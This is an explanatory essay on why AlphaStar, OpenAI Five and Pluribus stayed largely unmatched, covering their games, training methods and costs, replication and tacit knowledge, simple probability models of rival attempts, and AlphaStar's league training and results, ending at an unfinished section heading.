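# Superhuman game-playing AI that rivals rarely tried to match: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Pluribus

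## Game-playing AI and what it means to match a result

Researchers in game-playing AI build programs that play board, card and video games, usually aiming to beat strong human players. Three such programs drew wide attention in 2019. AlphaStar, from the London laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), plays the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five, from the San Francisco company OpenAI, plays the team video game Dota 2. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook's AI research group, plays six-player poker. Few public systems have matched them since, and the reasons matter for judging how long an AI method stays with the laboratory that invented it.

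Laboratories took up games as tests mainly because a game has a winner. When DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, opened the game to AI researchers, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) gave more reasons in *StarCraft II*. Other people designed the game to be difficult for humans, so researchers cannot adjust the task until their program succeeds. The software runs the same way everywhere, in as many copies as a laboratory can afford, and there are plenty of skilled players to compare against. Google's 2025 announcement *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* added that a game gets harder as the opponent gets stronger.

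*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the successive tests of AI in backgammon (1992), chess (1997), Atari console games (2013) and Go (2016) as stepping stones towards real-world problems. OpenAI (2018) moved on to video games because they are closer to the messiness of the real world than chess or Go, and because it hoped a system that could master one would have uses outside games.

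Games are still used to test AI, but with different contestants. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a public platform on which general-purpose language models play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing in conversation. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports on a contest at the original StarCraft between bots written by AI models and bots written by human programmers. Neither uses a game in the form that the 2019 systems played.

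### The three games

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. In its main competitive form, two players start at different points on a map, each commanding one of three races with different units. They gather minerals and gas, construct buildings, raise an army, and win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A player views the map through a camera that covers a small part of it and can usually see the enemy only near their own units. Players send scouts into the unseen areas, which they call the fog of war. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10^8 possible actions at any moment. A choice of building in the first few minutes may not show its effect until the armies meet, thousands of steps later. In 2017, even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft bots.

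Dota 2 sets five players against five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, chosen before the game from a pool of 117 at the time of OpenAI's work. The two bases lie in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy's base. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. Games take about 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues count about 20,000 decisions per game for a program that acts on every fourth frame, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

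No-limit Texas hold'em is the form of poker played in the main event of the World Series of Poker. Each of the six players receives two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over four betting rounds. In each round, a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise. "No-limit" means that players can raise by as much as all the money they have left. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot; otherwise, the best five-card hand wins. The only hidden cards are the opponents' private cards and those still to come. In the experiments in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), professionals played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, or one hand about every 80 seconds at each table. Luck dominates any single hand, so a fair comparison between players takes thousands of hands.

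The number of players also changes the theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns having any positional advantage. That guarantee does not hold with three or more players, so Brown and Sandholm set a practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

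### How the programs learn, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. The program chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on everything the program has observed so far. After the game returns a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good outcomes more likely. In StarCraft II, the natural reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

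A single reward at the end of a game gives little guidance for thousands of decisions, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for collecting resources or killing enemy units. When OpenAI removed these extras from a one-against-one version of its Dota program and rewarded only winning, training went about ten times more slowly. Researchers also have to choose how far ahead the program should look. They usually have it maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. At its rate of 7.5 decisions a second, this moved the point at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds ahead to five minutes ahead.

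The program also needs an opponent. In self-play it trains on games against itself or its earlier versions, starting from random moves, so the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. But in rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that learns only to beat its latest version may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. To guard against this, OpenAI played 80% of training games against the current version and 20% against past ones. Pluribus also uses self-play, but with an algorithm from a different family, which compares each action taken with the alternatives available at the time.

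A program can also begin by imitation, learning from recordings of human games to predict what the human did next. This avoids the long period of aimless play but requires having the recordings. Vinyals and colleagues released a set of expert StarCraft II games for this purpose. OpenAI Five and Pluribus used no human games.

Researchers report the computing power this takes in several units. The crudest is a count of chips. In June 2018 OpenAI was training on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of neural networks, and 128,000 cores of ordinary processors. Running the game itself is much of the work in a complex video game. One step of Dota's logic takes milliseconds, while a step of chess or Go takes nanoseconds. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, so a 64-core machine running for eight days does 64 × 24 × 8, or about 12,300, core-hours. For large neural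 networks the common unit is the petaflop/s-day, the computation done in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. A chip that sustains a tenth of that speed needs ten days to do one petaflop/s-day of computation. Converting core-hours into petaflop/s-days requires knowing how fast the cores were, so comparisons between poker and the video games are approximate at best.

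### Matching and replicating

Matching a result means reaching the same level of play in the same game under comparable conditions, by any method. Replicating it means doing so by following the published method, which depends on how much the makers released. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019), Carnegie Mellon and Facebook planned to publish pseudocode for Pluribus, a step-by-step description of the program, but withheld the working code because they feared its effect on online poker. A rival could try to replicate Pluribus from the pseudocode or try to match it with a different design. If the replication failed, the cause might be the description, and the level of play might still be within reach.

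Whether a new program has matched an earlier result depends mostly on what counts as "comparable conditions". Suppose a new StarCraft program beats a professional on one map while issuing 1,000 actions per minute (APM). Humans typically manage between 30 and 300 APM, and professionals often spike above 500. If the original program beat a professional with no limit on speed, the new program has matched it. If the original program was limited to about 180 APM, the rate that Vinyals and colleagues chose for their own experiments, the new program has not matched it, because it may have won through speed that no human could produce. The answer may change again if the new program must play equally well on maps it never saw in training.

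The choice of opponent matters just as much. The game has built-in computer players at ten levels, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing things an honest player could not. Even the cheating levels follow hand-written rules and a narrow range of strategies, which makes them easy to exploit, so beating them is weak evidence of how the program would fare against a professional.

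OpenAI's Dota 2 system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Two teams of five can be drawn from 17 heroes in about 4.9 million ways, and from 117 in about 2 × 10^16, so a rival who insisted on the full pool would be attempting a much larger task. The game also keeps changing. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that it was updated about every two weeks, so anyone who tries to match the result years later plays a different version of the game.

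Scientists routinely make judgements of this kind. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat experiments, describes researchers working out what should count as the same experiment and the same result, and whether a replication is worth the effort.

### Secrets and know-how

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or insight that makes an AI system better or cheaper to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such secrets could let a developer train powerful models with fewer resources, and that commercial interests increasingly keep them unpublished. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the broader term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, excluding raw data and the weights, the numbers that make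 up a trained model. These insights range from ones that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation to ones that need tens of thousands of lines of code.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that a published paper leaves out, often because the people who have it do not realise that it matters. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a well-known case, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. One missing detail, Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), was that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to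 be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and their laser did not work.

Deliberate secrecy and tacit knowledge are hard to separate in practice, and the laser story contains both. Some of the scientists Collins interviewed would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always shows that you have done the work but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. The first working laser dated from early 1968 and stayed classified for two years. Even so, one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced design, though they had apparently not thought of the simpler first version.

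Anyone who protects a laboratory's methods has a direct interest in delays like these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "shelf life" among the properties of an insight, meaning how long it stays useful as the field moves on and how long it takes another party to find the same thing. Some advantages last only weeks, others perhaps years. The expected shelf life affects how much protection is justified, but nobody can observe the actual shelf life in advance. The time that a published result stood alone is on record, which makes it a tempting substitute.

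Some results have taken a very long time to match. For about twenty years, nobody in the West could reproduce a measurement by physicists at Moscow State University of how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after a push. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed this partly to missing tacit knowledge. Writers on AI policy tend to expect much shorter delays. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier (2025)* says that news of AI improvements seems to leak quickly and that researchers have repeated breakthroughs with little information about how they worked. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* says that researchers who change jobs take their tacit expertise with them, regardless of confidentiality agreements.

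A rival may also lack only computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models and attributed 80–90% of the performance differences among the most capable to training computation. They found that techniques specific to one developer mattered more among smaller models. Game-playing systems may not follow the same pattern, but these findings are a reason not to assume that the leading developer must have a secret method.

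A game result may stand alone for years because of difficulty, lack of interest or secrecy. Difficulty, which here includes expense, means that others wanted the result but could not reach it with the people and machines they had. Lack of interest means that they could, or might, have reached it but preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Secrecy means that the makers held back something that rivals needed and could not work out for themselves. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same game, and the length of the gap is not enough to tell which ones do.

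## How to tell a hard result from an unwanted one

A mathematical problem can also stay open either because it is hard or because hardly anyone has worked on it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, which listed 700 as open in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on all 700 and got 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The mathematician Terence Tao has similarly said that if a problem was open for 50 years, most likely nobody ever really tried it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

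Other problems on Bloom's list are hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 for their interest and difficulty and gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each. The success rate was 3%, and 63 of the 68 were still open after some further attempts. The database labelled both the hard problems and the neglected ones "open".

### Five questions about an unmatched result

To explain why a game result stood alone, one can ask:

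1. What exactly did the makers achieve?
2. Who made a serious attempt to match it, and how did each attempt end?
3. What does an attempt cost?
4. What did the makers publish, and what did they withhold?
5. What would a second success earn?

The first step is to establish what the program achieved, since the other steps depend on it. The evidence is in the match records, which should cover the opponents, the number of games, the rules, and any limits on the program's speed or view of the game. Headlines leave most of this out, so a rival who fails to match the headline may have been attempting something nobody has done. A short series of games also proves less than it seems to, because a program that wins 55% of its games in the long run will win five in a row about one time in twenty. Some published results are also wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list prominent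 machine-learning papers that other researchers later contested. One, on a method called Doc2Vec, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

A serious attempt is a project with the people, computing power and stated aim needed to match a result. Papers, tournament results and code repositories record these attempts, but they favour teams that succeeded. Unsuccessful teams often publish nothing, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out that when others then repeat the failure, the duplication stays invisible. Machine learning researchers have little reason to write up failures. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that a new training method had only beaten a badly tuned competitor. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing the field would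 not value one.

A count of attempts can also be too high. A student who trains a StarCraft program on one graphics card is not trying to match AlphaStar, so that project should not count as an attempt. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to reading the Erdős figures as a success rate of 13 in 700, because the 13 include old solutions that the AI system merely located, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

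The main evidence of cost is the computing power that the makers report, plus an estimate of salaries. A figure for the final training run leaves out the failed runs before it. Costs can vary widely between attempts. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reimplement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, of which 162 succeeded. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) could work out how long 90 of the successes had taken, including pauses. The median was 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8, because some papers took months or years. A team that budgets for a typical attempt may run out of money before it succeeds.

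It is easy to look up what the makers released but harder to judge how much it helps a rival. Raff found no significant link between the release of code and success in reproducing a paper, but Raff never looked at the code, so the study did not measure how useful code is to people who do. Raff succeeded more often when papers stated their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and when authors answered emails. Those emails resemble the visits and telephone calls of Collins's laser builders, though researchers whose papers are sound may also be more willing to reply. Puzzlingly, Raff reproduced papers without pseudocode faster than papers that gave a terse outline of steps. Makers may also withhold things that rivals do not need, so secrecy alone does not show that what they withheld mattered.

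The value of a second success is often the hardest to establish. Prize money and product revenue are sometimes public, and citations give a rough measure of academic credit. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, scientists who finish a project and then find that a rival has published first get about 20% fewer citations, and the penalty grows with the time between the two publications. Clancy suspects that colleagues are much less forgiving when someone starts a project after the first result is public, which is the position of anyone trying to match a famous game program. Laboratories' own explanations need some care, since a team that failed has a reason to say it lost interest.

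### Why the length of the gap is not enough

Suppose that serious attempts begin at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and that each succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. Successes then arrive at a rate of *a·p* per year. If we divide *t* years into *k* short periods, the chance of a success in any one period is about *a·p·t/k*, and the chance of no success in any of them is (1 − *a·p·t/k*)^*k*. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

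P(no match after *t* years) = exp(−*a·p·t*).

Economists have long modelled patent races in a similar way. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes a family of models in which past spending does not affect the current chance of a breakthrough. Some historical evidence supports treating discovery as partly random. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of paper summaries, Simonton reports that a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events, predicts almost all the variation in how many people independently made the same discovery.

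The three game-playing systems date from 2019, so *t* is about seven years. The table compares three imaginary games.

| Game | Attempts per year (*a*) | Chance of success per attempt (*p*) | Chance of no match after seven years | Failed attempts to expect if there is no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely tried, fairly easy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.35 |
| Often tried, very hard | 2 | 0.025 | 70% | 13.65 |
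| Often tried, fairly easy | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |

The rarely tried game and the very hard one are equally likely to go unmatched, because *a·p* is 0.05 for both, so the length of the gap can't distinguish them. A seven-year gap is strong evidence only against the third case, in which many teams try and each has a good chance. It shows with 95% confidence that *a·p* is below about 0.43 per year, which could mean few attempts, a low chance of success in each, or both.

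Clancy does a similar calculation for scientific ideas. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%.

The model assumes that *a* and *p* stay constant, but they rarely do. Cheaper computing raises *p*, while fading interest lowers *a*. Suppose two teams a year attempt a game for two years, each with a 25% chance of success, and then attempts stop. The chance of no match falls to exp(−1), or 37%, by the end of the second year and stays there. Further years without a match add no information about how hard the game is.

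Medical statisticians meet the same problem in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death or relapse. When a study ends, some patients have not relapsed, so researchers know only that their time to relapse is longer than the time observed. They call such data right-censored. Raff treated failed reproductions this way, as papers that might be reproducible with more effort. But some patients will never relapse because they are cured, and a game that nobody will attempt again is like one of these patients. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* explains that researchers cannot directly observe who is cured, because the censored data include both cured patients and patients who will relapse later.

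In a long study with many patients, a relapse curve that levels off can suggest that some patients are cured. *No cure for cure models* warns against relying on this, because the end of the curve is the hardest part to estimate, and often few patients are still under observation by then. A single game provides even less evidence, just one result that nobody is known to have matched.

### What failed attempts add

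Records of failed attempts can help distinguish a rarely tried game from a very hard one when the gap cannot. If nobody has matched a result, the expected number of failed attempts is *a*·(1 − *p*)·*t*, shown in the last column of the table. The chance of seeing no failures is 70% for the rarely tried game and about one in a million for the very hard one.

Failures also put a limit on *p*. If each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this equals 0.05:

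upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Three failures give a bound of about 63%, so a task at which half of attempts succeed could easily produce them. Ten failures lower the bound to 26%. With no attempts, *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Medical researchers use similar formulas when a small trial finds no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the confidence level need not be 95%. At 80%, three failures give a bound of about 42%.

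Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. Thoroughness matters a great deal for games. If outsiders heard of only one failed attempt in ten, they would expect to hear of about 1.4 failures at the very hard game, and there is a 26% chance that they would hear of none. For the rarely tried game, that chance is 97%. A lack of known failures would still favour the view that few people tried, but only by about four to one.

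The formula also treats the attempts as independent. If ten teams work from a paper that omits the same crucial detail, we may learn little more from their ten failures than from one. The bound also applies only to attempts with similar resources. In September 2026, 63 of the 68 problems in the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark were still open. According to the research group Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October, which solved many of the 68 at once. The September failures were good evidence of what that month's systems could do for a few hundred dollars, but a poor guide to how long the problems would stay open.

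### When rivals stay away because the task looks hard

The model has a more serious weakness: it treats *a* and *p* as separate quantities, when laboratories choose what to attempt partly by their chances. Let *V* be the value of success to a rival and *C* the cost of an attempt. A rival who cares only about the expected return will try if

*p·V* > *C*,

where *p* is now the rival's own estimate of the odds. If success is worth $20 million and an attempt costs $5 million, a rival who puts the odds at 20% stays away and one who puts them at 30% goes ahead. Difficulty can also raise *C*, because a harder task needs more staff and computing power. So a game that nobody attempts may be one that everybody thinks is too hard, and the absence of attempts does not by itself show a lack of interest.

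Rivals may have good private reasons for their pessimism. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) analyses two players who each receive some information about a risky project and compete to be first. If one player has not invested, the other must consider that this player may have learned something bad about the project. A laboratory that quietly ran a small trial, got poor results and stopped would look from outside like one that was never interested.

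Public failures can also end attempts. Suppose that success is worth $12 million and an attempt costs $1 million, so rivals need a chance of success above 8.3%. They think there is a 50% chance that the published method works. If it does, each attempt has a 50% chance of success; otherwise, every attempt fails. The first team therefore has a 25% chance of success. That chance drops to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 5.6% after three, so nobody tries a fourth time. An observer sees three failures and then years without another attempt. The method may still work, since a working method would fail three times in a row one time in eight. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) derives a similar cut-off for players who learn as they go, who stop once their belief in the project falls below a level that rises with the cost and falls with the gain.

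If a result is cheap to attempt and still draws no attempts, that is good evidence that rivals saw little reward in matching it. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and success is worth $1 million. A rival should then try at any odds above 1%. When many capable teams know about a result this cheap to attempt and none tries, it is more plausible that success was worth much less than $1 million to them than that they all put the odds below 1%. If teams keep spending heavily after several failures, they evidently value success, and difficulty is the better explanation for why the result remains unmatched.

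Changes over time also help distinguish the two. If attempts begin as soon as someone announces a prize, the lack of a reward must have been holding people back, since the prize didn't make the task any easier. If the cost falls a hundredfold and still nobody tries, cost was probably not the main obstacle.

A third approach is to compare people who face the same task with different rewards. Hill and Stein did this in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. They judged how promising each protein was by the citations a scientist could have predicted beforehand. The most promising proteins were about 60% more likely than the least promising to attract a race between teams, and the resulting structures were of lower quality. The teams may have rushed, or the promising proteins may have been harder to solve. Hill and Stein therefore looked at federally funded groups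 whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Any extra difficulty should have affected these groups too, but their work showed a weaker link between promise and low quality. The equivalent for a game would be a publicly funded team told to match the result whatever the reward. If it succeeded quickly, other teams had probably stayed away for lack of reward.

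### Matches that go unseen

The model includes every success, but outsiders may hear about only some of them. A company may match a result privately and have no reason to announce it, particularly if the work was practice for something else. Economists who study research races assume this can happen. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms can conceal a success and leave the race whenever they like, and *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) notes that a company may see neither a competitor's breakthrough nor its silent exit. If only a share *q* of successes becomes public, the chance of seeing no match is exp(−*a·p·q·t*). Suppose that one success in twenty becomes public for the often tried, fairly easy game from the table. The chance of seeing no match in seven years is then 70%, the same as for the other two games, even though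 seven teams would have succeeded on average.

Private successes are hard to rule out, but it is a mistake to assume them whenever they suit an argument. Job advertisements, talks by former staff and later products sometimes reveal them. Without such evidence, one can say only that no one has publicly matched the result.

Work published in other languages is easier to find if people look for it. One of the Erdős problems that the AI system solved was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether solutions already existed took them longer than checking whether they were correct. Researchers can remain unaware of relevant work in other countries for decades. Clancy writes that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked everyone in America who might know how to solve a problem that had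 stumped him for 20 years, and then found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. A search for rivals to AlphaStar that covers only papers in English could miss some of the most important ones.

Some attempts match only part of a result. Three of the 13 Erdős answers, for example, solved only one part of a problem with several parts. For partial matches, Raff counted a paper as reproduced if independently written code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speedups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claimed 700-fold one. Game results have no such agreed rule. A program that beats professionals with one StarCraft race on one map has matched part of what a program playing all three races on many maps achieved. Counting this as a success would understate the difficulty of the full task, and counting it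 as a failure would overstate it. It is better to record the level of play and the conditions, and compare both with the original.

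## What AlphaStar achieved in StarCraft II

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019. The first beat two professionals in private matches, under conditions that many players thought unfair. The second played anonymously in StarCraft II's official ranked online games, under tighter limits, and reached Grandmaster, the top league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the final version worked.

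### Learning from human games

AlphaStar's neural network receives a list of the visible units and their attributes, plus an overview map. It chooses a type of action (such as move or build), the units to carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again. It has about 10^26 possible choices at each step. The 2017 estimate of 10^8 was for a different interface, closer to the screen and mouse a human uses.

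DeepMind first trained one network per race to imitate people by predicting a player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players with a match-making rating (MMR) above 6,200. MMR is Blizzard's equivalent of the Elo rating in chess. Imitation alone produced agents that averaged 3,699 MMR on the official ranking, above 84% of human players.

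The network also learned to follow a plan. The team extracted a statistic, *z*, from each recorded game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received *z* as an extra input, but the team set *z* to zero in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without a plan.

The plans mattered in the next stage, reinforcement learning, because random experiments rarely discover a new strategy in StarCraft. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries flying units, it will handle them badly and lose, and training will push it back to ground units. In some training games, the main agents therefore drew a plan, *z*, from a human game and earned extra reward for staying close to it. For the build order, this meant keeping the edit distance small, which is the number of changes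 needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's.

A penalty also kept the agents near human play throughout training. It grew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the imitation policy. For two sets of action probabilities *P* and *Q*, this is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)),

summed over all actions *a*. It is zero when the two agree on every action.

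The main reward was the result of the game, with no discount for distant rewards. With thousands of games running at once, the policy had usually changed by the time a game's data reached the training algorithm. The team combined existing corrections for this with a new method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which favours stretches of play that went better than expected. It works out a return *G* for each step *t*:

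- *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *G*ₜ₊₁ if the agent's next action looks at least as good as its average action in that situation;
- *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ otherwise.

Here *r* is the reward and *V* is the network's estimate of how the game will turn out. While the agent keeps playing well, each action gets credit for what actually followed. When the agent acts poorly, the calculation uses *V* instead, so the mistake does not count against the good moves before it. In a test against fixed opponents, adding UPGO raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

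Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human games helped in smaller experiments, with Protoss only and on one map. The full method scored 1,540 on their internal rating scale. Removing *z* lowered the score to 1,400, and removing the penalty as well lowered it to 1,020. An agent that used no human games scored 149, and by the team's rating formula it would lose to the full method about 97% of the time. These experiments stopped at 10^10 steps, which one agent's training hardware could process in a little over two days, so they do not show that learning from scratch would fail with much more computing power.

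### Why self-play needed a league

A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its latest version can keep repeating the same strategies while its training record looks excellent. Each version beats the previous one 100% of the time, but the fourth is identical to the first.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the program trains equally against all its past versions. If a third of its opponents play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, every move wins, loses and ties equally often, so the program gains nothing by switching. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the final version, this was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. The agent wasted many games on old versions it almost always beat. It could also ignore an effective but rare counter-strategy, because losing to it hardly affected the agent's average result.

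DeepMind therefore matched agents more often with opponents that beat them. If *w* is the agent's win rate against a past version, the chance of meeting that version is proportional to (1 − *w*)^*h*, so the agent never meets a version it always beats. A larger *h* concentrates play on the hardest opponents. For example, if an agent beats three past versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games when *h* = 1, and in 1%, 28% and 71% when *h* = 2.

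The larger change was to add exploiters, agents that are trained to find weaknesses in other agents and need not play well in general. DeepMind compared them to a training partner who practises one strategy to expose a friend's flaws. Every agent in the league starts from the imitation policy and periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league as a future opponent.

| Agent | Number | Trains against | Restarts from the imitation policy |
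|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | Each time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | With a 25% chance each time it adds a copy |

By the end, the league had created almost 900 players. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, showed a reporter a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited this move especially to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any gap.

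The smaller experiments support the design. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, just below the mixed method's 1,540. But it won only 46% of games on average against the past version of itself that it did worst against, compared with 71% for the mixed method on the same measure. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### What the training cost

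Each of the 12 agents learned from 16,000 simultaneous games, which ran on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each, or 4,200 cores. Each agent's neural network ran on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, with 128 TPU cores choosing actions and another 128 updating the network. The whole league therefore used 3,072 TPU cores and about 50,400 ordinary cores for 44 days. The ordinary cores were preemptible, meaning the operator could reclaim them at any time, which usually makes them cheaper.

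That adds up to about 3.2 million TPU core-hours and 53 million ordinary core-hours. At assumed prices of $1 per TPU core-hour and one cent per ordinary core-hour, the final run would cost about $3.8 million. This excludes the earlier versions, the experiments and the team's salaries. The team had worked on the project for roughly two years, and its paper has 42 authors.

David Silver, who co-led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that an academic institution could probably mirror the result if it used its resources effectively. He was responding to the suspicion that DeepMind owed its success to computing power, so he had a reason to play down how much it had used. The 256 TPU cores and 4,200 CPU cores given in some accounts cover only one of the twelve agents. The published method requires all twelve, because they train against each other.

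### Two versions, two results

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that AlphaStar won two matches 5–0 in December 2018, against TLO and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. MaNa beat a newer prototype in a live game on 24 January 2019.

| | January 2019 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
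| View | All visible units at once, except in the live game | Through a movable camera |
| Training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players who did not know which opponent was AlphaStar |
| Result | Ten wins, then one loss | 61 wins in 90 games |

AlphaStar's win over TLO is less impressive than its win over MaNa, because TLO normally plays Zerg but faced AlphaStar as Protoss. According to Synced (2019), TLO had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and judged his play "not pro level", though still in the top percentile of players. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind ranked him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

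Both men also faced a different agent in every game, 11 in all, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), so neither could use what he had learned about one agent's habits in a rematch. TLO defended MaNa by saying that it is very hard to play an opponent so unlike a human with no previous experience of it (Fortune, 2019).

The limited camera view, the shorter training and a weakness that MaNa had found could each explain AlphaStar's loss in the live match. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as it could no longer see the whole map at once. But the prototype that lost had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa points out that the agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long, and that they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

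For the final test, Blizzard let players on the European server opt in to possible games against AlphaStar. After 27 days of training, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.5% of players. DeepMind stopped testing this version after 50 games because players had spotted its three accounts, which had all played the same number of games over a similar period. It then tested the fully trained agents through several accounts, for 30 games per race. AlphaStar won 25 games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg, with matchmaking ratings (MMR) of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three ratings were Grandmaster level, and on average they put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

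AlphaStar's 18 wins in 30 games are consistent with a long-run win rate anywhere from about 42% to 75% against the same opponents. The Grandmaster result is still strong evidence, because AlphaStar was repeatedly matched with skilled opponents and beat most of them.

### Whether AlphaStar was superhuman

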